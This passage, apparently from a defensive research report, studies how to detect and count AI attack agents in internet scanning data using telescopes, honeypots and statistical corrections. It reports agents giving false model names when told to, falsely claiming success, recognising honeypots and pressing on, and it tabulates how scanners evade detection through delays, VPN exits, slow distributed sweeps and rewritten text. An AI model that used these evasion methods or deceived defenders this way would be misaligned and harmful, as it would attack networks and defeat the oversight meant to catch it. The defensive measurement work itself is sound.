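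Timing could provide a second test. If an address began attacking honeypots on the day its console appeared and stopped when the console disappeared, the framework would be a much more likely cause than an older program on the same machine. Shadowserver's daily data show many consoles appearing and disappearing. Exposed copies of PentAGI, another framework, fell from over 400 to below 200 in the week after 17 November. Some of those operators may only have hidden their consoles, so traffic that continued after a console disappeared could still come from an agent.

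Telescope operators could also search their archives for these addresses without applying a scanner threshold, as they could for the main PaperCut address. They would need the full list, but Shadowserver's public dashboard gives only totals, and its detailed reports go to the operators of the networks concerned.

Forged addresses are a greater problem at a passive telescope than at a honeypot, because the telescope never completes a handshake. GreyNoise's *Threat Signals* reported 242,666 new scanning addresses in one week that appeared to be in Hong Kong, and 99.7% of them never completed a connection. GreyNoise could not verify that the traffic came from those addresses. If an attacker forged 10 million source addresses at random, about ten would match the address of one of the 4,200 frameworks by chance.

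### Forged crawler names

A web request normally includes a user agent, a line of text in which the client identifies itself. For example, Anthropic's crawler for collecting web pages is named ClaudeBot. A passive telescope never receives the user agent.

In August 2026, GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to Target Credentials* described a group of scanners that used the names of 13 AI crawlers from eight companies. They requested private keys, password stores and `.env` files, where applications keep database passwords and other secrets. Their ClaudeBot user agent matched Anthropic's exactly, so a filter that checks only the name would treat the two alike.

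Requests under six of the names came from the same 824 addresses in almost identical volumes. Six genuine crawlers would be unlikely to match so closely, but a single program rotating through a list of names would produce this pattern. None of the requests under these six names was for `robots.txt`, the file in which a website's owner tells crawlers which pages to avoid.

AI companies publish lists of their crawlers' addresses so that website owners can check whether a request really came from the crawler it names. If a request carries the name ClaudeBot but its address is missing from Anthropic's current list, the name is almost certainly false. If the address is on the list and the sender completed a handshake, the request very probably came from Anthropic's systems.

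Neither result shows whether an AI agent is scanning. A crawler can collect pages for an AI company without a language model choosing each one, and an attacker can have Claude direct a scan from a server that isn't on Anthropic's list.

Attack frameworks have no official address lists, so analysts can't check their names this way. The FBI's December notice gives "artex-auth-pentest" as an example of a user agent in ARTEX attacks. This string is a useful search term because ordinary visitors have little reason to use it, but an operator can delete it and an unrelated attacker can copy it. The FBI warns that attackers may change their user agents after the first stage of reconnaissance and add reassuring words such as "authorized" or "security-scan".

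### Addresses that hide the operator

An operator can also keep its own address out of the data. GreyNoise's *99 IPs but a C2 ain’t one* describes an intrusion campaign in October and early November 2026 that affected at least 22 organisations. The attacker targeted servers that manage Check Point firewalls. All 99 addresses it used were either exits of the commercial service ExpressVPN or Check Point devices it had already compromised.

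GreyNoise lists the times of first and last use for 69 of the VPN addresses, and 39 of these were used for less than a minute. A daily scan would probably have missed such brief use, and it would have found only the VPN company's equipment. At the addresses that did not belong to the VPN company, a scan would have identified a victim's Check Point server, so the join would have accurately described the victim's machine instead of the attacker's.

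Much of GreyNoise's evidence came from a file server that the attacker had taken over as a relay. The attacker logged in to it with a forged cookie that allowed the same session to continue when the attacker's address changed from one VPN exit to another. A telescope would have had no such cookie to connect the addresses.

GreyNoise believes that the attacker used language models and agents for scanning, exploitation and writing tools, but also observed a person at the keyboard. One clue to the use of agents was that the attacker installed an SSH key on the file server on 5 October, which would have let it log in directly, but broke in again through the original flaw two weeks later. GreyNoise suggests that a problem in a multi-agent system may have caused this, though a forgetful person or a script that always began with the exploit could have done the same. GreyNoise does not report finding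 prompts or agent logs like those from the PaperCut campaign, so the use of AI remains the analysts' judgment.

Attackers can also hide behind home connections. GreyNoise describes an attacker who took over at least 143 storage devices, video recorders and other machines in 34 countries and installed software that sells their owners' bandwidth. Customers of the proxy service can then send traffic through these machines. GreyNoise notes that one address may carry a resident's legitimate logins and an unrelated attacker's traffic at the same time. If an agent scanned through such a proxy, a join would link its probes to the hijacked device instead of the machine running the agent.

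### Probes for AI services

When a source's address reveals little, its choice of target may seem to offer a clue. *Scanning for AI Models* (Bruneau, 2026) reports that a visitor to a honeypot began requesting files associated with AI software on 10 March. The files included stored credentials for Claude, OpenAI, OpenClaw (an agent harness) and Hugging Face (a site for sharing models). Bruneau had recorded 52 such requests by 13 April.

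All of them came from one address. Other contributors to DShield, a shared collection of sensor data, had reported only that address for this activity. It had been scanning Bruneau's sensor since 29 January, on ports commonly used for web traffic. The simplest explanation is that somebody added a few file names to an existing web scanner.

By July, scanners were looking for a wider range of AI-related targets. Santander Pelaez (2026), in *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, examined 14 days of logs from one small web server that ran no AI services. About 200 requests were for AI-related targets, including MCP servers, open language models and credentials for coding assistants. The requests for MCP servers came from 49 addresses, and each contained a correctly formed opening message.

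Santander Pelaez treats the correct message as a sign of a more capable scanner. The message shows that the scanner's author knew the protocol, but the published example is a few lines of fixed text that any script could send, with "client" as the client's name and "0" as its version. He also concludes from the 49 addresses that the scan was broad and distributed, and rules out a single researcher. But the Check Point attacker used more addresses than that, so the logs aren't enough to determine how many operators were involved.

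A botnet that appeared the same month sought similar targets. QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* describes a program that scans for machines, breaks into them and collects AI credentials. It has more than 20 methods of attack, and its targets include MCP servers as well as older software such as the Redis database. XLab calls NadMesh autonomous because its built-in scanning engine spreads it unattended, as worms did long before language models.

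The AI agent that Symantec's honeypot exposed was also looking for open language models, so the same target can attract both a botnet and an agent. Agents also often attack software that has nothing to do with AI. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, states that AI frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks, but not the techniques attackers use or the vulnerabilities they target.

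A telescope may also miss much of the scanning for AI services. NadMesh comes with more than 90 address ranges belonging to cloud providers, and if it scans no others, only rented cloud sensors will receive its probes.

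## Which signals remain when agents change their behaviour

Most published fingerprints come from operators who made no effort to hide them, so their current accuracy is a poor guide to how long they will last. To judge a signal's durability, it helps to ask what an operator would give up by removing it and whether a defender could still measure it afterwards. If operators lose nothing by removing a signal and removal leaves nothing to measure, the signal will disappear once they have a reason to care. Many operators will leave a signal in place if removing it would take time, reduce their coverage or lead to fewer successful break-ins.

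A signal can persist when agents change their behaviour without being evidence of an AI agent. For example, AI agents, people and botnets scanning for SSH servers all have to contact ports where SSH runs.

### Declared names

The model names that agents gave were the most accurate evidence in the honeypot tests, but an operator can falsify them by adding a few sentences to the prompt. Pasquini and colleagues tested this with six models, running five in Hermes Agent and the sixth, Claude Opus 5, in Claude Code. All six attacked the A2A trap, which imitates a company's internal change desk. To get the credentials, an agent has to name its model in every message and write several documents, such as an implementation plan and a notice to a control room.

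In some runs, the team told the agents to conceal which model they were and to give a particular false name if asked. The three false names it used were all of real models outside the 15 that its classifier covered. The baseline runs had the same task but no such instruction. The table gives the share of runs in which each method identified the right model.

| Evidence used | No instruction | Told to give a false name |
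|---|---|---|
| Declared name | 95% | 8% |
| Writing style | 81% | 77% |
| Any plausible declared name, otherwise writing | 100% | 8% |
| Declared name only if the classifier knows that model, otherwise writing | 100% | 79% |

The agents gave the false name in 92% of the runs and their own in the other 8%. The classifier still recognised most of them by their writing. The four-point drop may be due to chance, as there were only six models.

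Pasquini and colleagues propose the rule in the last row as a defence. It worked here because all three false names belonged to models the classifier didn't know. The rule would accept a false name that belonged to a known model, which the experiment didn't test. It would also reject the true name of a new model, which gives up the main advantage of declared names. For example, it would have discarded the name DeepSeek-V4.1, which one of the team's traps collected on the public internet.

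The 77% may not hold in other settings. Without the false-name instruction, accuracy based on writing was 81%, compared with 54% on the same trap in the main test, which used all 15 models and seven tasks. In the main test, the classifier identified these six models from their writing in 53% of runs on average, so they were not unusually easy to recognise. The difference probably comes from using a single task that the classifier already had examples of.

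The instruction also concerned the agents' names, not their style. The team did not test agents that have another model rewrite their text or that switch models during an attack.

### Constant header values

A fixed header value is just as easy to remove if the scanner doesn't need it. ZMap's developers randomised the tool's fixed IP ID without any measurable loss of replies, and telescopes can't use that field to identify scans with the randomised value.

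Scanning traffic can remain identifiable after attackers change the label it carries. SIPVicious, a set of programs for testing internet telephony servers, identifies itself in its requests as "friendly-scanner". *Analysis of a “/0” Stealth Scan from a Botnet* (Dainotti, King and colleagues, 2012) reports that the attackers behind a 2011 telephony scan, who had probably used SIPVicious code as a reference, replaced that label with "Asterisk PBX", the name of ordinary telephony software. The researchers could still identify the scan's packets because each request contained a ten-digit user name and unusually formatted sender and recipient fields. A silent telescope could record these details because the requests used UDP.

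Accidental marks like these can last longer than labels because an operator has to know about them before removing them, so publishing a mark tends to make it disappear sooner.

### Scanning more slowly or from more addresses

A source can stay below a scanner threshold by sending fewer probes, but it then needs more time to cover the same space. Suppose a telescope monitors D addresses and counts a source as a scanner once it contacts k of them within a window of length w. A source below the threshold contacts at most k − 1 monitored addresses per window. If M sources share a sweep of all IPv4 addresses, they therefore need at least

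T = D × w / (M × (k − 1))

Kempen and colleagues chose a threshold of 25 addresses in 15 minutes. A single source that stayed below it would need about 13 years to probe all 10.9 million addresses in the UCSD telescope, while a thousand sources splitting the addresses could do it in just under five days. Sources that pick addresses at random would need longer, because their hits arrive unevenly and some 15-minute windows would exceed the threshold by chance.

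The defender can slow an evasive scan further by counting over a longer period. With a threshold of 25 addresses in a day, the thousand sources would need about 15 months. But a longer window also catches more misconfigured devices, and a source address may pass to another user before the day is over.

Slowing a scan doesn't reduce the number of packets a telescope receives, since a full sweep sends 10.9 million to the UCSD telescope at any speed. Anand and colleagues note that large telescopes detect even moderately paced random scans within seconds, and *Zooming Into the Darknet* argues that a sufficiently large one also detects slow scans easily. However, someone still has to recognise that a slow scan's packets belong to the same scan.

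One way to detect a sweep is to count packets by port instead of by source. Spread over five days, the 10.9 million packets come to just over 2 million a day, a tiny part of the roughly 85 billion the UCSD telescope would receive daily at the rate measured in April 2025. But spread over 65,536 ports, that daily total averages only 1.3 million packets per port, and most ports receive less than the average because a few are so busy. A sweep of a little-used port would therefore stand out in that port's total even if none of its sources did.

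The 2011 telephony scan shows both sides of the trade-off. Dainotti and colleagues found that its roughly 3 million sources reached an average of 6.85 telescope addresses each. Dark Reading's *Botnet Spotted Silently Scanning IPv4 Address Space For Vulnerable VoIP* reports that about a million of them sent only one probe. After 12 days, the scan had still missed 13.4% of the telescope's addresses.

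Coordination among the sources was further evidence that they were related. The bots sent requests in the same format and together scanned the address space in a strict order. Unrelated scanners would be very unlikely to do both.

Haas, Wilkens and Fischer (2020), in *Scan Correlation*, developed a general method for finding such groups. They compare two sources on ten features, including their ports, the number of hosts they probe and how close their addresses are. The overall similarity is a weighted average,

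sim = Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i

where s_i is the similarity on feature i, from 0 to 1, and w_i is that feature's weight. A clustering step then groups sources whose similarity exceeds a chosen limit.

The team applied the method to 15 minutes of traffic on a cable between the United States and Japan. One group had 27 sources in a single block of 32 addresses, all using port 30443 as both source and destination port. Each source probed between 591 and 799 hosts. Only 15 of them appeared in a single /24, where each probed one to three hosts. An organisation with a /24 would have had little reason to notice any one source, but the shared port and neighbouring addresses would still link them. The recording can't confirm that one attacker controlled all 27.

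The clustering system built by Kallitsis and colleagues uses a related signal, the share of addresses in a network block that are scanning. Both methods work poorly for sources that send very few probes. Haas and colleagues discard such sources, and a minimum of five probes left only 30% of the sources in their data. The same minimum would have removed at least the million sources that sent a single probe in the 2011 scan.

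An operator can make coordination harder to recognise, but this usually means duplicating work, missing targets or doing extra preparation. An agent working from a target list avoids this trade-off because it doesn't need to cover the address space. Coordinated sources are also weak evidence of AI, since botnets split scans across many machines long before language models could run them.

### Delays and fixed procedures

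Agents can also change the timing of their actions. *Known By Their Actions* tested this on websites, where a script recorded the clicks, scrolls and keypresses of agents using 14 models. Timing was the strongest evidence of which model was acting. Random delays sharply reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on undelayed visits, but retraining on delayed visits restored most of it. The retrained classifier relied more on what the agents did, such as where they clicked.

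The researchers also told the agents to follow a fixed browsing procedure. On one set of shopping tasks, this lowered the classifier's score from 0.917 to 0.443 (1 is perfect), and retraining raised it to 0.955. A classifier trained on visits with and without the procedure scored about 0.9 on each, so a defender who anticipates a change can prepare for it.

Retraining requires labelled examples of the new behaviour, which a defender can collect only after noticing or predicting the change. The fingerprints also depended on the harness. A classifier trained on agents in one harness did little better than chance when tested on the same models in another, but training on both restored most of its accuracy.

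New models were a greater problem. Seed-2.0-Lite was among the easiest models to identify when the classifier had been trained on it. Without that training, the classifier did worse than chance at flagging it as unknown on three of the four task sets.

The defender also needs to record enough behaviour. The score, averaged over the four sets of tasks, rose from 0.27 after 10 recorded events to 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. In the harness test by Pasquini and colleagues, three of the six errors came from sessions of only four to six requests.

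An agent that picks random addresses would have to send about 39,400 probes before 100 of them reached the UCSD telescope. At one probe every five seconds, that would take more than two days. A SYN packet also contains far less information about the agent than a click on a web page does.

### Ports, source networks and exposed consoles

An operator searching for a service has to probe that service's port, so the port remains a reliable sign of what the scanner is looking for. But a list of the ports that agents currently prefer would go out of date quickly. Griffioen and colleagues found that targeted ports and scanner locations change drastically within weeks or months.

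The addresses an agent scans are a less durable signal than the ports it scans, because an agent with a target list can skip dark addresses without losing anything.

Operators can change source networks by paying for a VPN, a proxy or another rented server. Even when they don't, the source network is weak evidence that a scanner is an agent, because agents often run on rented servers and so do many other scanners. Among the 1,000 networks with the most scanners, hosting companies accounted for 82.6% of the scanners that Kempen and colleagues detected at their cloud sensors and 39.5% of those at UCSD.

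Activity from a network can also end without warning. On the days it was active, one network in the same study sent 41% to 74% of all packets received by the sensors hosted by the cloud company Vultr. It alternated between bursts and silence, then stopped before the measurements ended. A detection rule based on that network would have been useful for less than three weeks.

Operators can even more easily hide exposed control software, such as the ARTEX consoles, and exposed logs. Pasquini and colleagues note that Unit 42 used such logs to identify DeepSeek and Hermes Agent in one campaign.

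### Decisions and writing

An agent must make decisions to carry out an attack, and forcing it to decide differently may make it less effective. *AgentTrace* (2026) uses decisions to identify models instructed to pose as GPT-4o. It asks an agent to copy ambiguous strings into a tool call and examines how the agent repairs the resulting failures. However, the tester sets the agent's task, while a honeypot can influence an attacker only through the service it offers.

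A honeypot can make writing part of that service, as the A2A trap did. Rewriting is the main untested threat to this method. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) had another model rewrite chat responses from five models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, then trained a new classifier on each kind of rewritten text.

| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy among five models |
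|---|---|
| Original | 97.8% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised | 58.1% |

Guessing would be right 20% of the time, so even the summaries preserved some information about the original model. The models evidently differ in what they include as well as in their wording.

A defender would be in a weaker position than Sun and colleagues, who had 10,000 training texts per model, all rewritten in the same way as the test texts. A defender may not know that any rewriting took place. Accuracy also rose with text length, levelling off at about 256 tokens (roughly 200 words). Pasquini and colleagues published a sample session in which every entry is shorter than that, although their classifier can combine several entries.

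Models can also become more alike without anyone trying to disguise them. Sun and colleagues trained two models from different companies on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues. The accuracy of telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. If developers increasingly train on one another's output, writing style may become a weaker signal.

If several models wrote parts of one session, the classifier used with the traps would average their styles and output a single label, so it would identify at most one of them.

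The harness's traits, such as its time limits and the way it hides passwords, don't depend on the model's name or style. To change them, an operator would have to alter the harness, which takes more work than editing a prompt and could disrupt the agent's tools. It is therefore reasonable to expect these traits to last, but the published tests used harnesses with their default behaviour, not ones altered to avoid recognition.

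### The signals compared

In the table, "shown" means that researchers measured the effect of a change or that a documented campaign demonstrated it. "Argued" means that the conclusion follows from how scanning or the software works.

| Signal | Sensor needed | Cost of changing it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared model name | Honeypot that requires a name | Almost none | Shown to fail: accuracy fell from 95% to 8% |
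| Constant header value | Passive telescope | Almost none if the scanner doesn't need it | Shown to fail: ZMap's fixed IP ID |
| Total traffic from a full sweep | Large passive telescope | Reduced coverage | Argued to survive at any speed |
| Coordination among sources | Large passive telescope | Repeated or missed targets, extra preparation | Shown to survive in the 2011 botnet scan, but not specific to AI |
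| Timing of actions | Sensor that records dozens of actions | Slower attacks | Shown to weaken when agents add delays |
| Pattern of actions | Website or honeypot | Possibly a less effective agent | Shown to survive on websites after retraining |
| Port of the desired service | Passive telescope | Giving up the search | Argued to survive, but not specific to AI |
| Choice of addresses | Sensors in the targeted networks | None with a good target list | Argued to fail at silent telescopes |
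| Source network | Any sensor | Price of a VPN, proxy or server | Shown to fail: the Check Point campaign used VPN exits and victims' devices |
| Exposed control software | Internet-wide scan | Almost none | Argued to fail once operators hide it |
| Harness limits and password hiding | Honeypot that holds a long exchange | Altering the harness | Argued to survive |
| Writing style | Honeypot that requires text | Rewriting, or another model | Shown to survive a false-name instruction, with accuracy of 77% against 81% |

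### The contest between agents and decoys

Agents may have the advantage because they can change faster than defenders can respond. An operator can edit a prompt or switch models in minutes, while the defender has to notice the change, collect new examples and retrain. Decoys also lose value as they become known, and Pasquini and colleagues themselves call deception "a depreciating asset". In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) found that agents correctly identified known honeypots 97% of the time when their prompt told them what to look for, compared with 19% when it didn't.

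Defenders have an advantage because they decide what a visitor must supply to get what it wants from a decoy. Pasquini and colleagues tested a prompt injection alongside a trap that required a model name. Agents gave their true model name in 14 of 15 runs, and none treated the required field as hostile during the attack. By contrast, every agent that received the prompt injection recognised it. Some then called the server a honeypot but continued the attack.

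Many attackers use publicly available models and harnesses, so defenders can also test a new decoy against the same agents before deploying it. Pasquini and colleagues used trial attacks to revise their traps, and after each attack their system asked the agent whether it had suspected a honeypot and why it had acted as it did. Defenders can't test a decoy this way against a private model or a heavily modified harness.

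Suspicion may also hinder the attacker. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 130 professional security testers. Those who knew that decoys might be present made less progress and spent more effort, even when they couldn't reliably identify the decoys. Agents may react differently, since checking one more server takes them little effort.

On present evidence, the agent has the advantage at a silent telescope, because the defender can't influence what the visitor sends and most of the distinctive marks are easy to remove. A well-designed decoy gives the defender the advantage once an agent begins a long exchange with it. But most of the evidence for decoys comes from agents whose operators weren't trying to defeat decoys, and the false-name experiment tested only one simple countermeasure.

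A more demanding experiment would measure accuracy after each of several rounds in which both sides revise their methods. Researchers could run it now, because Pasquini and colleagues have published the code for their traps and for the system that designs them, though attackers can study that code too.

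## Estimating what share of scanning is AI-run

Identifying individual agents doesn't by itself show how common they are. When labelling one source, an analyst can gather more evidence or leave a doubtful case undecided. To estimate the AI-run share, the analyst has to account for every source, including the doubtful ones, but doesn't have to determine which sources are agents. Even with some wrong labels, the analyst can still estimate the share accurately if they know how often those errors occur.

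### Eighty agents among 560,000 sources

Suppose a telescope records 560,000 sources, 80 of them run by AI agents, and a classifier detects 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the other sources. The example is invented, but the source counts are realistic. The 2025 Merit samples contained about 560,000 sources, and Shadowserver recorded attacks from just over 80 addresses with AI frameworks in two weeks.

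The classifier flags 72 agents and about 5,600 other sources, so only one flagged source in 79 is an agent, even though it classifies 99% of all sources correctly. Counting every flagged source as an agent would put the AI-run share at 1.01%, about 71 times the true share of 0.014%. Detecting every agent would add only eight correct flags. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help far more, reducing the false alarms from about 5,600 to 56.

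It is hard to show that a classifier has such a low false-alarm rate. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) used web interactions to distinguish people, bots and AI agents, and its best model mistook none of 360 bots for agents. Even with that result, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.83% at the 95% confidence level, which would produce over 4,600 false alarms among the 560,000 sources.

### Correcting the flagged share

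Let p be the true share of agents, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate. The flagged share q consists of correct flags and false alarms:

q = d × p + a × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In the example, it gives (1.0127% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.0143%, or 80 sources, which is the correct number.

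The correction is reliable when the trait being measured is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) flagged 26.1% of a set of add-ons for AI agents as having security flaws, and the correction raised that only to 26.5%. In the telescope example, the flagged share and the false-alarm rate are almost equal, so the corrected estimate depends on a tiny difference between them. The table shows how the estimate changes if the true false-alarm rate is 1% but the analyst assumes a slightly different one.

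| Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated number of AI-run sources |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 708 |
| 1.0% | 80 |
| 1.1% | −550 |

An error of 0.1 percentage points is seven times the share the analyst is trying to measure. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the estimate is negative, and so meaningless, whenever the flagged share is below the assumed false-alarm rate.

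Measuring a 1% false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 sources known not to be agents. Measuring it to within half the true share of agents takes about 7.5 million, 13 times as many sources as the telescope recorded. Even if the analyst knew the rate exactly, the number of false alarms would vary by chance, and the 95% confidence interval for the number of agents would run from zero to about 240.

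Medical researchers have had this problem with far more common conditions. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) discusses an antibody survey whose team first checked its test on 371 samples known to be negative, three of which tested positive. Nearly every method then gave a confidence interval for prevalence that included zero. The team had to add results from 2,953 more negative samples to better estimate the false-positive rate.

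Telescope researchers have no comparable supply of known negatives. Gao and colleagues' labels cover Mirai, scanning tools and organisations that scan openly, but a source with any of these labels could still be run by an AI agent. Public blocklists aren't a representative sample. Kempen and colleagues warn that the lists they used are skewed towards addresses noisy enough that someone reported them.

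A published estimate should include this uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did so by repeating its calculation 10,000 times, each time resampling the data and drawing new values for both error rates. A telescope study could do the same, but it should resample whole networks or scanning groups, because sources with the same operator tend to produce the same errors. The resulting interval may be too wide to be useful, as *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) cautions about the same correction in drug discovery.

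### Error rates that go out of date

The formula also assumes that the error rates measured in a test still apply to the traffic under study. If agents change and the detection rate falls from 90% to 60% without the analyst noticing, the estimate drops from 80 agents to 53. If ordinary scanners change instead, and the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 1.1%, the estimate rises to about 709. An update to a popular scanning tool could distort the estimate more than a new generation of agents would.

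*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) trained four detectors on browser sessions from people and older bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions from AI agents, a kind of visitor missing from the training data. One neural network classed 39.1% of the agent sessions as human, and another classed 34.5% as human. A third detector caught every agent, but it relied on incidental clues such as the absence of scroll events, which an updated agent could easily generate. Retraining the second network with agent sessions gave it a perfect score, but only on agents like those in the new training data.

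Attack agents are also changing quickly. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that the security company ReversingLabs analyzed 184 builds from 11 versions of ARTEX. The agents changed their user agent with each burst of login attempts and replaced blocked addresses within minutes.

Researchers would therefore have to keep measuring both error rates, for example by repeating the labelled experiment every month with current models, harnesses and scanning tools.

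### Surges and new combinations of ports

A telescope can detect changes in scanning without labelling any source. The simplest method compares each port's daily traffic with its usual level and flags large increases. Another identifies ports that many sources suddenly start probing together, as Mirai's infected devices did with ports 23 and 2323.

Searching for new combinations of ports produces many coincidences. There are about 2.1 billion possible pairs, so a daily test of all of them with a false-alarm rate of one in a million would flag around 2,100 pairs a day by chance. Analysts can reduce this number by testing only pairs probed by at least a few dozen sources, but this excludes small groups of agents.

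GreyNoise's *Ten Days Before Zero* covers 147.8 million sessions of scanning and attacks that the company's decoy sensors recorded over 103 days, from December 2025 to March 2026. The sessions targeted products from 18 makers of firewalls, routers and similar equipment. GreyNoise (2026) says it flagged surges, days on which activity rose far above normal, then checked whether the maker of the targeted products disclosed a new flaw soon afterwards. Around half of the 104 surges came within three weeks before such a disclosure, and the median lead time was 11 days.

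These companies disclose flaws often, so some surges would precede a disclosure by chance. SC Media's *GreyNoise finds attacker activity surges before vulnerability disclosures* puts the result at 36% more than chance would produce. If this is a relative increase, about 37% of surges would have preceded a disclosure by chance alone. The study also matched surges to disclosures by company, so a surge could count even if it targeted a different product from the one with the flaw.

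The surges weren't independent either. GreyNoise's *The Internet Changes Before the Advisory Drops* counts 68 surges before a matching disclosure, but these disclosures covered only 33 flaws, and eight of the surges preceded the disclosure of the same Cisco flaw. In an earlier study of 216 surges, GreyNoise found that 80% were followed by a disclosure within six weeks; the figure in the later study was just under two thirds.

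Cybersecurity Dive notes that GreyNoise sells threat intelligence that includes information about such activity, so the company has a commercial interest in the result. However, its report calls the findings "hypotheses worth investigating" and distinguishes them from validated detection methods.

Session counts predicted disclosures better than address counts did. Before the Cisco disclosure, sessions rose while the number of addresses fell by 81% to 95%, which GreyNoise interprets as a shift from broad searching to attacks on chosen targets. A silent telescope records no sessions and would probably miss most of the targeted attacks.

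### Why speed doesn't show AI

If AI agents help attackers exploit new flaws sooner, the delay between disclosure and attack should shrink. Telescopes that reply to incoming traffic can measure this delay. *The CVE Wayback Machine*, by Pauley, Barford and McDaniel, used a cloud-based telescope of this kind to study how attacks on newly disclosed flaws develop over time.

But a short delay can have other causes. Some attackers know of a flaw before its disclosure. On 24 September 2026, GreyNoise recorded attempts to exploit a Citrix flaw more than three days before the flaw became public. Other attackers copy published exploits. Unit 42 matched 11,079 public exploits to known flaws and found that 14% came out before the manufacturer's patch and another 23% within a week after it. An ordinary script can send any of these exploits as soon as it is available.

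The documented cases don't show that agents are faster. Attacks on React2Shell reached a telescope two days after the flaw's disclosure, and nothing in the data indicated that agents were responsible. The PaperCut operator deployed AI agents four days after disclosure. Even if AI shortens the average delay, it may do so by helping people write exploits that conventional scanners then deliver, which isn't AI-run scanning.

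### A design that combines sensors

A better estimate would use a passive telescope to measure scanning volume, replying sensors to label a random sample of sources, and outside records to check the labels.

To choose the sample, the telescope could apply a secret formula to each source address and select one address in 100. It would forward new connection attempts from the selected sources to decoys and ignore the rest. Every source would then have the same known chance of selection, however many packets it sends.

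In the invented example, a 1% sample would contain 5,600 sources and an average of 0.8 agents, with a 45% chance of containing no agents. The telescope should therefore also forward every source that the classifier flags, once the source sends another probe. If every flagged source did so, the decoys would receive the 72 detected agents, about 5,600 false alarms, and a 1% sample of the unflagged sources.

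Each labelled agent is then weighted by one divided by its chance of selection, so a flagged agent counts as 1 and an agent from the unflagged sample counts as 100. The estimate would usually be 72 and would average 80, because about one time in 13 it would be 172 or more.

Each mistake in the unflagged sample also changes the estimate by 100 agents. If the decoys wrongly labelled one ordinary visitor in 1,000 as an agent, they would add about 550 false positives to the estimate. Unlike the classifier alone, the decoys would label fewer than 100 visitors as agents, so people could read every exchange and reject the doubtful ones.

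These calculations assume that every forwarded source talks to the decoy and reveals what it is. In practice, each step leaves out some agents.

The telescope misses agents that work from target lists and mostly records those that launch fast tools. The design can therefore estimate the AI-run share only for scanning that reaches unused addresses.

Many forwarded sources won't continue the exchange. In the Spoki experiment, only about 30% returned after the telescope answered. If 30% of a 1% random sample responded, 1,680 sources would interact with the decoys. Finding no agents among them would still be compatible with an AI-run share of 0.18%, or about 1,000 of the 560,000 sources, even if the sources that didn't respond were no different from those that did. An agent may also return from another address, and its label would then be lost or attached to the wrong source.

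Once connected, some agents will recognise the decoy. Pasquini and colleagues cite attack agents that can skip any host they suspect of being a honeypot. Their own SSH trap obtained a model name, true or false, in 87% of runs. Even a false name suggests that the visitor is an agent, so false names are less of a problem here than when identifying the model. But a script can also send a model's name, so a name alone shouldn't be enough to label a visitor as an agent.

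Outside records are most useful for checking the detection rate. Researchers could take sources that investigators have independently linked to agents and see what share the decoys labelled as agents. This would probably overstate the detection rate, because investigators tend to find careless operators.

Provider records have a different bias, because they cover only that provider's models. The mix of accounts can also change, so a check against older records could be misleading. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the share of banned accounts the company rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

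Lists of exposed attack frameworks go out of date even faster. The Hacker News reports that an ARTEX console typically stayed reachable for eight days, so researchers would have to match consoles to traffic by date.

### Packets, sources, sessions and campaigns

These records also count different things.

| Record | Unit | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Passive telescope | Packets or sources | Favours fast, broad scans |
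| Replying sensor | Sessions | Counts persistent visitors many times |
| Scan for attack frameworks | Addresses | Misses hidden consoles and counts moved ones twice |
| Provider's records | Accounts | Covers only that provider's models |
| Incident reports | Campaigns | Favours careless operators |

The AI-run share can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured in packets or sources. Suppose one of the 80 agents scans all of IPv4 while the other 79 pick their own targets. Merit's telescope would receive about 476,000 packets from the first agent and perhaps a few hundred from the other 79 combined. If that one agent stopped, the AI-run share of packets would fall sharply, but the AI-run share of sources would barely change.

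Session counts can be just as lopsided. GreyNoise found a scanning cluster that produced 13 million sessions in 90 days from a single block of 256 addresses in Paris, where it reports 74 observable hosts. Classifying that cluster as AI-run would add millions of sessions to the AI-run total but at most one campaign. Agents can also inflate session counts by mistake. Hunt.io's *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* describes a campaign in which one agent's unsupported claim of success led to more than 27 further tests, all of which failed.

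Converting between units requires information that a telescope doesn't have. The PaperCut campaign used hundreds of agents but only two known source addresses, so counting sources would have greatly underestimated the number of agents.

The error rates must use the same unit as the flagged share. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on AI agents that handle transactions, measured its detection rate per type of defect, but the correction formula needed the rate per turn of conversation. It therefore presented its corrected figures only as an order-of-magnitude illustration. A telescope study would have the same mismatch if it measured a classifier's accuracy on sessions and applied the result to sources, since a few sources with many sessions could dominate the test.
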